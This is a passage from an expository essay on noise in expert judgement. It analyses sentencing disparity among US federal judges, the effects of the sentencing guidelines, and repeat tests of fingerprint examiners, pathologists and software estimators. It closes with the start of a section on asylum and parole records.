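Level noise is about 2.5 years, and system noise is √(12.2 + 6.5), or about 4.3 years. Pattern noise makes up almost two thirds of the system noise variance. The same calculation for the cases, (3,316 − 12.2) / 208, gives a standard deviation of 4.0 years between cases. Sentences therefore depended slightly more on the judge than on the case, even though the cases ranged from a first offender who helped with a fraud to an armed robber with four convictions.

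This noise is 62 percent of the average sentence, a little more than the 49 to 58 percent estimated for the insurance underwriters. *Questioning Blackmun’s Thesis* (Grunwald, 2015) reports figures from an article by Brian Forst and Charles Wellford, apparently on the same survey, with an average standard deviation of 5.2 years for the robberies and 3.3 years for the frauds. Combining the two gives about 4.4 years, close to the recalculated 4.3.

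In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), a newspaper essay drawn from their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of "more than 3.5 years". If sentences followed a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 4.3 years would produce a larger average difference, 4.9 years. But prison terms do not follow a normal distribution. In one of the cases, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life, according to the University of Chicago's podcast *Big Brains*. A few extreme terms raise a standard deviation more than an average difference, which may explain the discrepancy. The 1981 tables don't show the spread within each case, which is needed to check this.

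Judges disagreed even more about the other parts of a sentence. The facts of the case accounted for 1 percent of the variation in supervised time and 4 percent of the variation in fines. Clancy and colleagues call the disparity in whether to imprison the offender at all "modest", because differences between judges' averages accounted for only 10 percent of the variation. But the interaction between judge and case accounted for 53 percent, because judges who sent about the same number of people to prison often sent different people.

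Each judge saw each case only once, so the 3.5 years of pattern noise includes occasion noise. A second interview, like the repeat tests that fingerprint examiners have taken, would have divided this figure into a stable part and an occasional part without adding to the total. The study's estimate of disparity is therefore probably not too low, although Clancy and colleagues thought it was because it left out each judge's instability over time. If a judge was in a severe mood during the interview, the sentences in the data already reflect it.

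### Where a judge's pattern comes from

Most of the pattern noise arose because judges gave the same facts different weights. Clancy and colleagues calculated how much of the variation came from each judge's response to six of the facts.

| Judge's own response to | Share of variation in prison time | Share of variation in fines |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| Record | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Amount | 2.3% | 36.0% |
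| Age | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Role | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| Plea or trial | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Total | 22.8% | 46.3% |

The largest entry for prison time, 11.7 percent, can also be expressed in years. On average, judges gave bank robbers 5.5 years more than fraudsters, but this gap varied between judges with a standard deviation of about 3.8 years. The gap was about nine years for a judge one standard deviation above the average and less than two years for a judge one standard deviation below. Clancy and colleagues infer that judges had quite different ideas of how serious white-collar crime is compared with common crime.

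Two judges can have the same average sentence but be harsh on different kinds of offender. An earlier study, which sent federal judges in and around New York reports based on 20 real cases, found such pairs. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, some of those judges were relatively lenient with drug traffickers and harsh with white-collar offenders, while others did the reverse. Comparing their average sentences would have shown little of this difference.

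The six weights explain 22.8 of the 34 points of pattern noise. The remainder has a mean square of about 6.7, or a standard deviation of 2.6 years, which is an upper limit on any occasion noise that changed from one card to the next. The true figure must be lower, because the remainder also includes the judges' different views of weapons and criminal organisations. The calculation would miss a mood that lasted for the whole interview, since it would look like a permanent trait of the judge.

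Some evidence suggests that the weights were more than a passing mood. Later in the interview, the judges rated how much each fact should affect a sentence, and in some cases these ratings correlated above 0.9 with the effects in the sentences they had already given. This shows consistency only within ninety minutes. The audit *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* used a different check. Its statistical model gave each judge personal weights for the features of a paper, and the variance from those weights collapsed when the researchers randomly rearranged the data. If an overly flexible model had produced that variance, it would have remained after the shuffling.

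Judges also disagreed about what a sentence is for. After the sentencing task, the interviewers asked each judge to name the main goal of the sentence in four of the cases. The choices were general deterrence (discouraging other people), special deterrence (discouraging this offender), incapacitation (keeping the offender off the streets), rehabilitation and retribution. General deterrence was the most common choice, at 33 percent, but a majority of judges agreed on a goal in only four of the sixteen cases. For a young offender with a long record who had led a fraud worth less than $1,000, each of the five goals got between 16 and 24 percent.

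In about half of the cases, judges who wanted to incapacitate the offender gave the longest sentences, and those who wanted to rehabilitate him usually gave the shortest. This is weaker evidence than the weights, because Clancy and colleagues accepted some differences as significant at the 0.20 level, which chance alone would reach one time in five, and because the judges named their goals after choosing the sentences. A judge who had just given someone twelve years might well say that the goal was incapacitation.

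Some of a judge's pattern comes from personal reactions that can't be described as a general weight given to some factor. A judge whose parents lost their savings to a fraudster may be severe only with fraudsters who target old people. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) note in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that individual judges may include and weigh factors idiosyncratically from one case to the next. The cards contained little that could provoke such reactions, because they left out the offender's family, appearance and history.

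Judges' opinions also affected their average sentences, and therefore level noise. In a subsample of 116 judges, attitudes and region together accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in average prison time, though this figure is probably somewhat too high because the researchers tried many variables on few judges. Judges who valued incapacitation gave longer terms, as did conservatives and Southerners. Years on the bench and other biographical facts explained little more of the variation.

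The judges disagreed about how severe a given punishment is. The interviewers had them rate combinations of prison, supervision and fines, and Clancy and colleagues used the ratings to build a severity scale for each judge. Differences in perceived severity accounted for 39 percent of the variation on the resulting measure, compared with 16 percent for a general tendency to be harsh or lenient. Two judges who think a crime is equally serious can therefore choose different prison terms because they disagree about how severe a three-year sentence is.

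### Short cards and full files

Seven facts are far fewer than a court file contains, and the judges may have imagined the missing details differently. Clancy and colleagues replied that, in earlier research, sentencing and parole officials rarely used more than about five factors. Grunwald argues that short cases could also hide disagreement, because they leave out the controversial details, such as childhood abuse or mental illness, over which judges might differ most. Judges may also not try very hard with imaginary offenders. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, the criminologist Andrzej Uhl calls their answers "cheap talk" and suspects that some researchers mistake inattention for noise.

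Judges seem to disagree somewhat less about real defendants. In New York and Chicago, judges met in sentencing councils to compare recommendations on real cases before one of them passed sentence. Two judges on the same council differed on average by a third to a half of the mean sentence, according to a 1975 study that Grunwald cites. For the sixteen imagined offenders, the average difference between two judges was about 70 percent of the mean sentence, although those 208 judges came from all over the country, while council members worked in the same court.

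In *Noise in judicial decision‐making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) collected the answers of 232 candidates in a Polish examination for judges. The candidates spent up to 390 minutes on the same burglary file of more than 100 pages, wrote a judgement and justified it at length. The result affected their careers, so they had a strong reason to concentrate. One candidate would have given the burglar probation and another a year in prison. Overall, 54 percent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 percent community service, 9 percent immediate prison and 5 percent a fine.

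These candidates were early in their careers, and more experienced judges might agree more. But people hoping to impress an examiner have good reason to avoid eccentric sentences. Neither inattention nor a shortage of facts can explain the spread. Because the exam used only one file, the results don't distinguish harsh candidates from those who reacted strongly to this defendant. The surveyors' firm would have had the same problem if it had asked only about repair 1.

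### Is a settled habit noise or bias?

Clancy and colleagues concluded that judges "appear already to be using self-made guidelines", which differ from one judge to the next. It seems odd to call these differences noise, because a judge who always gives robbers nine years more than fraudsters is predictable to a lawyer who appears in that court every week.

Mikhail Arbuzov's *Decision System Engineering* uses "noise" only for occasion noise and calls a judge's lasting errors bias, some of it common to all judges and the rest personal. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call the personal part level noise and stable pattern noise. Both vocabularies describe the same quantities, so the dispute is about which name leads people to the right conclusions.

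Arbuzov made this choice because a personal error accumulates when the same person keeps judging. An interviewer who sees all of an employer's applicants tilts every hire in the same direction. Similarly, if a town's only federal judge is hard on robbers, every robber there gets a longer sentence, and chance plays no part in which judge they get. In a courthouse with twelve judges and random assignment, the same habit in one judge affects about one robber in twelve, and robbers can't know in advance who will get that judge.

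The distinction also affects the remedy. If a court averaged the views of three independent judges, system noise in the sixteen cases would fall from 4.3 years to 2.5. Asking one judge three times would reduce only occasion noise. Even if occasion noise were at its ceiling of 2.6 years, about 3.8 years of noise would remain. Using the word "noise" for both parts makes it easy to forget that asking the same judge again does not correct that judge's consistent tendencies.

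Averaging also fails for habits that the judges on a panel share. Arbuzov gives the variance of an average of *k* judges' personal errors as

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where σ² is the variance of one judge's personal error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of judges who sit together. With a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges remove personal error about as well as 1.1 independent ones. A panel of three Southern judges in 1979 would have kept whatever severity Southern judges had in common.

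For a court system that assigns cases at random, "noise" is the better word for a judge's habits, because defendants get their judge by chance and the habits of different judges differ in direction. "Bias" is more useful to a judge examining her own record, since she can do something about a consistent tilt. Neither word implies that the habit is innocent. Suppose that judges give Black defendants sentences that are six months longer on average, but some judges add a year and others add nothing. In the error equation, the six-month average is bias and the differences between judges are pattern noise, although prejudice produces both.

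### Sentences without a true value

In Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a reviewer of *Noise* makes the more basic objection that sentencing is an evaluative judgement with no correct answer, and questions how there can be noise without a signal. The reviewer adds that if errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, getting everyone to agree may be worse than leaving them to differ.

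The objection is partly right. Without a true sentence, nobody can claim that the average of 208 judges is more accurate than one of them. But the 4.3 years of noise can still be measured, just as the surveyors' noise can be measured without the repair bills. The complaint about noise does not need a true sentence either, because if two identical offenders get three years and twelve years, at most one of those sentences is right. Robert Jackson, then the US Attorney General, argued in 1940 that a sentence should not depend on "a purely fortuitous circumstance; namely the personality of the particular judge". The reviewer agrees that varied sentencing is unfair and rejects only the claim that it is error.

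Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, define disparity as the variation in sentence that would result if every possible combination of officials dealt with the same offender. The definition reflects the fairness argument that the judge's identity shouldn't matter. People can accept that argument and still disagree about whether crack cocaine deserves a longer sentence than powder cocaine, which is a separate question about proportion.

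If a crime deserves a range of punishments, say five to nine years, and judges may differ within it, that would excuse part of the noise, but not a standard deviation of more than five years for the bank robberies. Even within the range, a prisoner serving nine years would still want to know why an identical one was serving five.

The legal scholar Kevin Cole called sentencing disparity an "empty idea", as Hofer and colleagues report, because "treat like cases alike" means nothing until someone decides which cases are alike. This is a serious problem for studies of real sentences, since two judges who disagree about whether an offender's small children are relevant also disagree about whether two cases are the same. It is much less of a problem for the sixteen cards, because each card was identical for all 208 judges and so was the same case under any theory of punishment.

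Grunwald takes the opposite approach and assumes that each type of case has an ideal sentence, without saying what it is. He challenges Supreme Court Justice Harry Blackmun's remark that "A step toward consistency is a step away from fairness". Blackmun was writing about the death penalty, but critics of sentencing guidelines similarly argue that rules ignore relevant details and so push sentences away from the ideal. For example, a guideline might add the same amount of prison time for any gun, although most judges would take two years off if the gun was unloaded.

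Grunwald replies that uniformity also brings sentences closer to the ideal, because it removes the very long and very short ones. In one of his examples, a guideline shifts all sentences two years too high. Sentences are five years from the ideal on average when the standard deviation is six years, and 3.5 years away when it is four. He then simulated many combinations of bias and reduced spread, starting from the assumption most favourable to the critics, that judges without guidelines get the sentence exactly right on average. He found that the benefit of uniformity may often be larger than the harm from bias.

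If guidelines cut the noise in the sixteen cases by a fifth, from 4.3 to 3.5 years, the squared noise would fall by 6.7. According to the error equation, the guidelines could then move every sentence about 2.6 years away from the ideal before the mean squared error got worse. This calculation treats a year too many in prison as equally bad as a year too few, an assumption that the Prospect reviewer questions and many people would reject.

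### What the guidelines changed

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, called judges' freedom in sentencing "terrifying and intolerable" and helped to organise the study there that used real case reports. In one of its cases, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Liberals worried about unequal treatment and conservatives about leniency, and together they passed the Sentencing Reform Act in 1984. The resulting guidelines took effect on 1 November 1987. They consist of a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the offender's criminal history on the other. The top of the sentencing range in each box is about 25 percent above the bottom, and judges had to stay within the range unless they could justify a departure.

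The guidelines replaced each judge's private weights with a common set, which should reduce both level noise and pattern noise. Nobody repeated the 1979 survey to check. Researchers instead compared judges' average sentences, relying on the random assignment of cases in many courthouses, which should make each judge's caseload about equally serious over time.

Anderson and colleagues found that the expected difference between two typical judges in the same office was 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87, and 11 percent, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The difference shrank proportionally less in months than as a percentage because sentences got longer, with the figures implying that the average rose from about 29 months to about 35. Some of the greater uniformity therefore came from longer sentences for defendants who would otherwise have drawn a lenient judge.

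These percentages measure only level noise. Two judges with equal averages can disagree about every defendant, and Hofer and colleagues call the differences in averages the "tip of the iceberg" of what appears when judges sentence identical cases. The differences in averages also look smaller in real courts than in the 1979 survey. The survey's level noise of 2.5 years implies an average difference between two judges of about 2.9 years, or 41 percent of the mean sentence, more than twice the 17 percent that Anderson and colleagues found in real courts. This is probably partly because the survey compared judges from different regions, while Anderson and colleagues compared judges in the same courthouse.

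Hofer and colleagues also used random assignment and judged the guidelines a modest and uneven success. Disparity fell overall, but it did not improve for some types of case, and regional differences in drug trafficking sentences grew. An earlier study of three districts, which Grunwald cites, found that the differences between judges had doubled in two of them.

The guidelines may also have moved some discretion to police and prosecutors, whom these studies do not measure. The U.S. Sentencing Commission notes that police can keep buying drugs from a dealer until the quantity triggers the sentence they want, and that prosecutors can bargain over which facts to report. In a survey of probation offices in the mid-1990s, 43 percent of districts said the facts behind plea agreements were accurate and complete in no more than half of cases.

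In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in United States v. Booker, and two decisions in 2007, Gall and Kimbrough, gave judges still more freedom. Grunwald used data from a 2010 study by Scott, which covered a small part of the federal system, to calculate how far the average judge's sentences were from the court's mean. The distance was 4.6 months (15 percent of the average sentence) before Booker, 6.2 months (18 percent) after it and 9.0 months (26 percent) after the 2007 decisions. Anderson and colleagues instead measured the difference between two judges, which is about 1.4 times as large if judges' averages are normally distributed, so 26 percent corresponds to a difference of about 37 percent. A later study with data from all federal districts found a similar rise.

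*Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC at Syracuse University, compares 873 judges in 159 courthouses who sentenced 301,326 defendants between January 2016 and December 2020. It calculates each judge's median prison sentence, then the gap between the highest and lowest medians in each courthouse. The gap was 16 months or more in half of the courthouses, more than 60 months in five, and zero in seven.

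| Courthouse | Judges | Lowest median (months) | Middle judge | Highest median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 23 | 0 | 30 | 64 |
| Manhattan | 33 | 0 | 24 | 45 |
| San Diego | 16 | 10 | 12 | 30 |
| Miami | 12 | 21 | 27.3 | 37 |

A difference between extremes grows with the number of judges, so it is much larger than the difference between two typical judges and can't be compared with the 11 percent from the early guideline years. In Philadelphia the judges were spread over the whole range, so one eccentric judge can't explain the difference.

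TRAC cautions that these differences don't prove unwarranted disparity, because courthouses don't always assign cases at random and semi-retired judges sometimes take on specialised work. A difference of zero also doesn't prove that judges sentence alike. Two judges in Providence, Rhode Island, may have the same median sentence while one is harsher on robbers and the other on fraudsters.

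## Fingerprint examiners and pathologists shown the same case twice

The 1979 survey could not separate occasion noise from lasting disagreement, because no judge saw the same card twice. The only way to measure occasion noise directly is to give the same expert the same case again, after a gap long enough for them to forget it and with no sign that it is a repeat.

A test that shows experts the same case twice needs to rule out other explanations for why their answers match or differ. An expert who remembers the case can copy the old answer, and one who notices the repeat may do so on purpose to look reliable. An expert who has learned something in the meantime may have a good reason to change the answer, and that change isn't noise. The materials should also stay the same. In the research behind *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, pathologists read 48 skin biopsies twice,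 at least eight months apart, using the same glass slides both times.

### Twenty-five pairs of prints, seven months later

A latent print is a mark that someone left by accident, often at a crime scene, and it may be smudged or partial. An examiner compares it with an exemplar, a cleaner print from a known person. The examiner first decides whether the latent has enough detail to compare, and there is no numerical standard for how much is enough. If it does, the examiner declares a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

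*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) describes a retest in which 72 fingerprint examiners repeated part of a test they had taken seven months earlier. In the original test, which the same team published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers had chosen hard pairs and knew which ones came from the same finger. The pairs from different fingers were look-alikes found by searching an FBI database of some 580 million fingers.

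Each of the 72 examiners got 25 fingerprint pairs from their own first test. The researchers did not tell them that the pairs were repeats or how they had done the first time. The 25 included every pair the examiner had falsely matched and up to five they had falsely excluded, and the researchers drew the rest at random.

| First decision | Prints came from | Retests | Same decision again |
|---|---|---|---|
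| Match | Same finger | 265 | 89.1% |
| No conclusion | Same finger | 527 | 90.9% |
| Exclusion | Different fingers | 470 | 90.6% |
| No conclusion | Different fingers | 175 | 73.1% |
| Exclusion (wrong) | Same finger | 226 | 30.1% |
| Match (wrong) | Different fingers | 4 | 0% |

"No conclusion" includes latents that the examiner thought too poor to compare. Most changes were into or out of this category rather than between a match and an exclusion, so the examiner was usually unsure whether there was enough information to decide. Of the 29 correct matches that examiners failed to repeat, 20 became "no conclusion" and nine became exclusions.

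Examiners' decisions about whether a latent print was worth comparing followed a similar pattern. They repeated 93 percent of their verdicts that a print was good enough for a match and 85 percent of their verdicts that it was useless. They repeated only 55 percent of their verdicts that a print was good enough for an exclusion but not for a match.

### What happened to the mistakes

In the first test, five examiners made six false matches, a rate of about 0.1 percent, and no two examiners falsely matched the same pair. Examiners were shown four of the six pairs again, one of them in a separate retest after three months. They changed two of their decisions to exclusions and two to inconclusive. This is reassuring, but the evidence is thin because even if examiners had a 50 percent chance of repeating each false match, there would be a one in sixteen chance that they repeated none of the four.

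False exclusions were far more common. The 169 examiners wrongly excluded 7.5 percent of same-finger pairs, and 85 percent of them did it at least once. On the retest they repeated 30 percent of these errors. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have made 19 percent of the same errors. A second examiner who does not know the first verdict is therefore more likely to catch a false exclusion than the original examiner is months later, partly because a few examiners make a disproportionate share of these errors. American laboratories must have a second examiner verify matches, but only some verify exclusions.

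The examiners' error rate did not change significantly on the retest, after adjustment for the mix of pairs. They made 24 new false exclusions on 792 same-finger pairs that they had not wrongly excluded the first time. Many of the errors were now on different pairs, a change that the average error rate alone would not show.

Low error rates can hide inconsistency in another way. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, Monson, Smith and Peters (2022) had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases, and estimated a false-match rate under 1 percent. *A call for open science in forensics* describes the repeatability in the same research programme as "rather weak" and criticises the lack of outside access to the raw data. The low error rate and the weak repeatability could both be right, since an examiner who switches between a match and "inconclusive"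 on two bullets from the same gun never makes a false match.

The newest large fingerprint study was designed to measure accuracy and agreement between examiners, which takes only one look at each pair of prints, so it does not settle how often examiners repeat their own decisions. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, 156 examiners judged 100 pairs each in 2022.

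### Clear cases and borderline cases

Forty-nine pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies and, at least nine months later, read the same 60 slides again. The middle columns of the table show how often they agreed with their own earlier diagnoses and how often pathologists in the study agreed with one another on the first reading. The last column comes from an earlier stage of the research, which compared 115 pathologists' readings with the joint diagnosis of three specialists.

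| Diagnosis | Agreement with oneself | Agreement with colleagues | Agreement with the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no abnormal growth pattern | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| Atypia | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 96% |

Atypia means that the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, and ductal carcinoma in situ consists of cancerous cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct. The categories divide a continuum, with milder and more serious diagnoses on either side of atypia. For atypia cases, the 115 pathologists chose a milder diagnosis than the specialists 35 percent of the time and a more serious one 17 percent of the time.

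By these figures, a pathologist who diagnosed atypia would have nearly an even chance of diagnosing the same slide differently a year later. A diagnosis of atypia can lead to closer monitoring or preventive drugs, and between 64,000 and 160,000 American women receive one each year. The specialists' diagnosis is also an imperfect standard. They agreed unanimously on only 75 percent of the slides before discussing them, and no evidence shows that their categories predict patients' outcomes better than anyone else's.

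The fingerprint examiners' changed decisions were also concentrated in the pairs that had divided them in the first test. The random part of the retest included 389 same-finger pairs. Examiners had been unanimous in the first test about whether to declare a match on 257 of these, and at least one examiner changed a decision on only two of those. On the other 132 pairs, at least one examiner changed a decision on 44. The examiners' own difficulty ratings also helped predict which matches they would repeat. They repeated 92 percent of the matches they had rated easy or of medium difficulty, and 69 percent of those they had rated difficult.

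Whether examiners are unanimous depends on how many are asked. In *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) took seven pairs of prints on which 9 to 15 examiners had all agreed and gave each pair to 25 to 34 more examiners, and none of the seven stayed unanimous.

A study in which each expert reads each case once can identify borderline cases but can't show why experts disagree on them. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) had eight specialists each read 792 suspicious skin lesions once. All eight agreed on 53.5 percent of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 that the panel finally classed as non-invasive melanoma. In 72 cases no diagnosis won a majority, so the most experienced member decided. That member had diagnosed more invasive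 melanomas and fewer non-invasive ones than anyone else on the panel, so 72 labels in the data set, which the researchers released partly for training diagnostic AI, reflect one person's diagnostic tendencies.

### Splitting the noise with two agreement rates

Agreement with oneself and agreement with colleagues are enough to separate occasion noise from lasting differences. Score a yes as 1 and a no as 0. Two verdicts on the same case then differ by either 1 or 0, and squaring changes neither number, so the share of pairs that disagree equals the average squared difference. For two independent judgements, the average squared difference is twice the variance. Therefore

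disagreement between colleagues = 2 × system noise²

disagreement with oneself = 2 × occasion noise²

and the second rate divided by the first is the share of system noise variance that comes from the occasion.

In a study by Ulery and colleagues, examiners were not unanimous about whether 197 latent prints were good enough for a match. On these prints, examiners repeated their own verdict 83.3 percent of the time and matched a colleague's 75.2 percent of the time. Halving the disagreement rates of 16.7 and 24.8 percent gives a variance of 0.0835 for occasion noise and 0.124 for system noise, so occasion noise accounts for 67 percent of system noise variance. For comparisons of prints from different fingers, Ulery and colleagues put this share at about 70 percent.

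For the biopsies, the rate at which pathologists disagreed with themselves was 82 percent of the rate at which they disagreed with each other for atypia (47 divided by 57), and between 70 and 76 percent for the other diagnoses. These ratios are rough, especially for invasive cancer, where the two rates are only three points apart. Still, if they hold, most disagreement between two pathologists would also occur if one pathologist read the same biopsy twice, and switching pathologists changes the diagnosis only a little more often than asking the same one again.

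The remaining third of the fingerprint noise is lasting and includes both level noise and stable pattern noise. Hicklin and colleagues looked for the part due to differences in strictness, or how much detail an examiner demands before saying yes. When they predicted an examiner's verdict on a disputed latent from the majority verdict of other examiners, they were wrong 19 percent of the time. Adding how often that examiner said yes in general cut this to 14 percent.

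They then calculated how often examiners should reach different verdicts on the same print if only the print and the examiner's strictness mattered. If an examiner would say yes to a print 90 percent of the time, the chance of two yeses is 0.9², or 0.81, and the chance of two noes is 0.1², or 0.01, so the two verdicts differ 18 percent of the time. For a print at 50 percent, they differ half the time. The observed rates nearly matched these predictions. Examiners with lasting quirks about particular prints would have repeated their verdicts more often than predicted, so stable pattern noise seems to be small here. Among the 1979 judges, by contrast, personal weights explained most of the pattern noise.

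### Seven software estimators

Estimates in hours allow a full three-way split of the noise. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven experienced software consultants to estimate the hours they would need for each of a series of changes to a web-based system. The consultants worked through 60 written requests in three sessions about a month apart. Six tasks appeared twice, in different sessions, and 48 tasks appeared once to hide the repeats.

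The widely quoted result is that two estimates of the same task by the same person differed by a mean of 71 percent. The median was lower, at 50 percent, because a few very large differences raised the mean. Jason Collins's blog post *Noise* mistakenly reports 71 percent as the median. One consultant estimated 8 hours for a task and later 25, while in seven of the 42 pairs the two estimates were identical.

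Neither figure is comparable with the insurers' percentages. Grimstad and Jørgensen divided the higher estimate by the lower and subtracted one, so 10 hours and 15 hours differ by 50 percent. The insurers' pairwise index divides the difference by the average of the two estimates, which gives 40 percent.

Grimstad and Jørgensen published every estimate, so anyone can split the noise into its components. Logarithms suit these data because they turn ratios into differences, so a change from 1 to 2 hours counts the same as one from 20 to 40. On the log scale, the average squared difference is 0.35 between one consultant's two estimates of a task and 0.88 between two consultants' estimates of the same task. Halving these gives an occasion variance of 0.18 and a system noise variance of 0.44. The consultants' averages over the six tasks give the level noise, by the method used for the 1979 judges.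 Subtracting the level and occasion variances from the system noise variance leaves the stable pattern noise.

| Component | Share of system noise variance | One standard deviation multiplies or divides an estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | 33% | 1.47 |
| Stable pattern noise | 27% | 1.41 |
| Occasion noise | 40% | 1.52 |

Occasion noise is the largest component, but its share is much smaller than among fingerprint examiners. The consultants disagreed persistently about how long work takes in general and about which tasks take longer. The study had only seven people and six tasks, so the order of the three components could easily change. The researchers had also picked three consultants for high accuracy in an earlier experiment and three for low accuracy, which may have widened the differences between them.

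Occasion noise guarantees some error, even when the estimates are right on average. If a task takes 12.5 hours, someone who estimates 10 hours one month and 15 the next is off by 20 percent each time. Adding up the estimates for the six tasks only reduced the median difference from 50 to 36 percent. Consistent estimates can also be wrong, and Grimstad and Jørgensen point out that someone who answers "10 hours" to everything is perfectly consistent but useless. It is unclear whether the more consistent consultants were more accurate, because the correlation between inconsistency and past error was −0.3 but changed to 0.4 when one consultant was left out.

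### Why one person gives two answers

In a borderline case, a small change in what the expert sees could flip the verdict. Ulery and colleagues cite work by Itiel Dror and others in which the same examiner counted a different number of minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits, when shown the same print again. The expert could also see the same features but require more of them than before. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because seeing fewer features and requiring more can both lead to a "no". Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners took longer over decisions close to their own threshold and rated them harder, which is consistent with both explanations.

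The false exclusions look more like lapses of attention. Difficulty ratings did not predict which ones an examiner would repeat, and the repeated ones did not cluster on particular pairs. One would expect both the link to difficulty and the clustering if all the false exclusions had been borderline calls.

Context can change a person's answer to the same case. In earlier fingerprint experiments, examiners changed decisions both with and without biasing information. Ulery and colleagues kept such information out, so context cannot explain much of what they measured. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite experiments in which irrelevant details in a software specification strongly affected estimates, even when the estimators knew the details were irrelevant. Weather, mood and hunger may have similar effects, and researchers have looked for these in court records.

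Limits on memory and attention should matter more when a judgement has many parts to hold in mind. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a study by Morera and Budescu in which people were more consistent when they used a decision method that split the problem into pieces than when they judged it whole. This supports the insurers' advice to score the parts of a case separately, though it doesn't show whether memory or attention was the limit.

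Economists have a formal version of these ideas called cognitive noise, the subject of Oprea and Woodford's *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (2026). In a standard model of this type, a person never works with a quantity *x* directly, only with an internal reading *r* that equals *x* plus a fresh random error. Someone who knows that the readings are unreliable should pull each one towards *m*, the typical value for cases of that sort:

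estimate = m + β(r − m), where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here σ² is the variance of the true quantities and ν² is the variance of the reading error. If σ² is 1 and ν² is 0.25, β is 0.8. The occasion variance, which is the variance of repeated estimates of the same case, is then β²ν², or 0.16, and estimates of a case 2 above the typical value are 0.4 too low on average. If ν² rises to 1, β falls to 0.5, the occasion variance rises to 0.25, and estimates of the same case are 1 too low on average.

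In this model, occasion noise and a systematic error therefore have the same cause. When the reading error is very large, β approaches zero and the person gives almost the same answer every time, like the estimator who always says 10 hours. That person would therefore get an excellent score on a repeat test.

The software data fit one common assumption of these models, that the mind represents quantities on a roughly logarithmic scale, so errors grow in proportion to size. In the eight pairs where both estimates exceeded eight hours, the average difference was 65 percent, compared with 73 percent in the other 34. Grimstad and Jørgensen report 93 percent for the larger jobs and 68 percent for the smaller, but the estimates they print do not produce those numbers. The data cannot be used to test the pull towards typical values, because the experiment did not compare the estimates with the hours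 the work took.

### Remembered cases and artificial ones

Remembering a case from the first viewing makes occasion noise look smaller than it is. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists scored the same 15 samples for a lung cancer marker on two consecutive days. Their two scores agreed 95.9 percent of the time on whether a sample passed a 1 percent cut-off and 91.4 percent of the time for a 50 percent cut-off. The pathologists might have remembered some of the samples overnight, so these rates are probably too high.

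The fingerprint tests suggest that memory has only a modest effect on consistency when experts see many cases. In the first test, there were 900 instances of an examiner happening to see the same latent twice, typically a week apart. Examiners repeated their verdict on whether the latent was good enough for a match 92.2 percent of the time. After seven months the figure was 89.7 percent, so most of the inconsistency was already there within days. The small drop could come from fading memory or from real changes in the examiners, who had become slightly more willing to call a latent good enough.

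Test conditions can distort the result in either direction. The examiners could not return to an earlier decision, whereas in casework they have hours or days to reconsider and can consult a colleague. They knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful or more eager to reach a conclusion. The pairs were harder than those in a typical caseload, and an easier mix would have raised every agreement rate. The 72 examiners who took the retest had a higher false exclusion rate in the first round than the others, 8.8 percent against 6.4.

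A controlled test also removes influences that vary in real work. Grimstad and Jørgensen used specifications that were clearer than most and had less irrelevant detail, and suspect that estimators are even less consistent on the job. The pathologists had one slide per biopsy and could not order extra stains or ask for a second opinion, either of which might settle a doubtful case of atypia. Agreement on a laboratory's final report could therefore be better than these tests suggest, while a single unchecked decision on a busy day could be less repeatable than in any of them.

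## Asylum and parole rulings: looking for noise in court records

The fingerprint examiners unknowingly judged old cases again. Nobody can run that test on a judge in court, because the first ruling decides the case. But courts have large archives of past rulings, and in many places a clerk or a computer assigns new cases without regard to their merits.

Random assignment should give judges similar mixes of cases, as in the studies of sentencing guidelines, so judges who apply the same standard should grant nearly the same share of claims. In a court that grants a share p of claims, the grant rate of a judge who decides n of them will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 36 percent and n at 117, that is 4.4 percentage points, so a judge who applies the same standard as the rest of the court would almost always grant between 27 and 45 percent. A much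 larger gap comes from the judge and is level noise.

Comparing judges within each type of case also reveals some pattern noise. If one judge grants a larger share of Colombian claims than a colleague but a smaller share of Haitian ones, the two weigh those claims differently, regardless of their overall grant rates.

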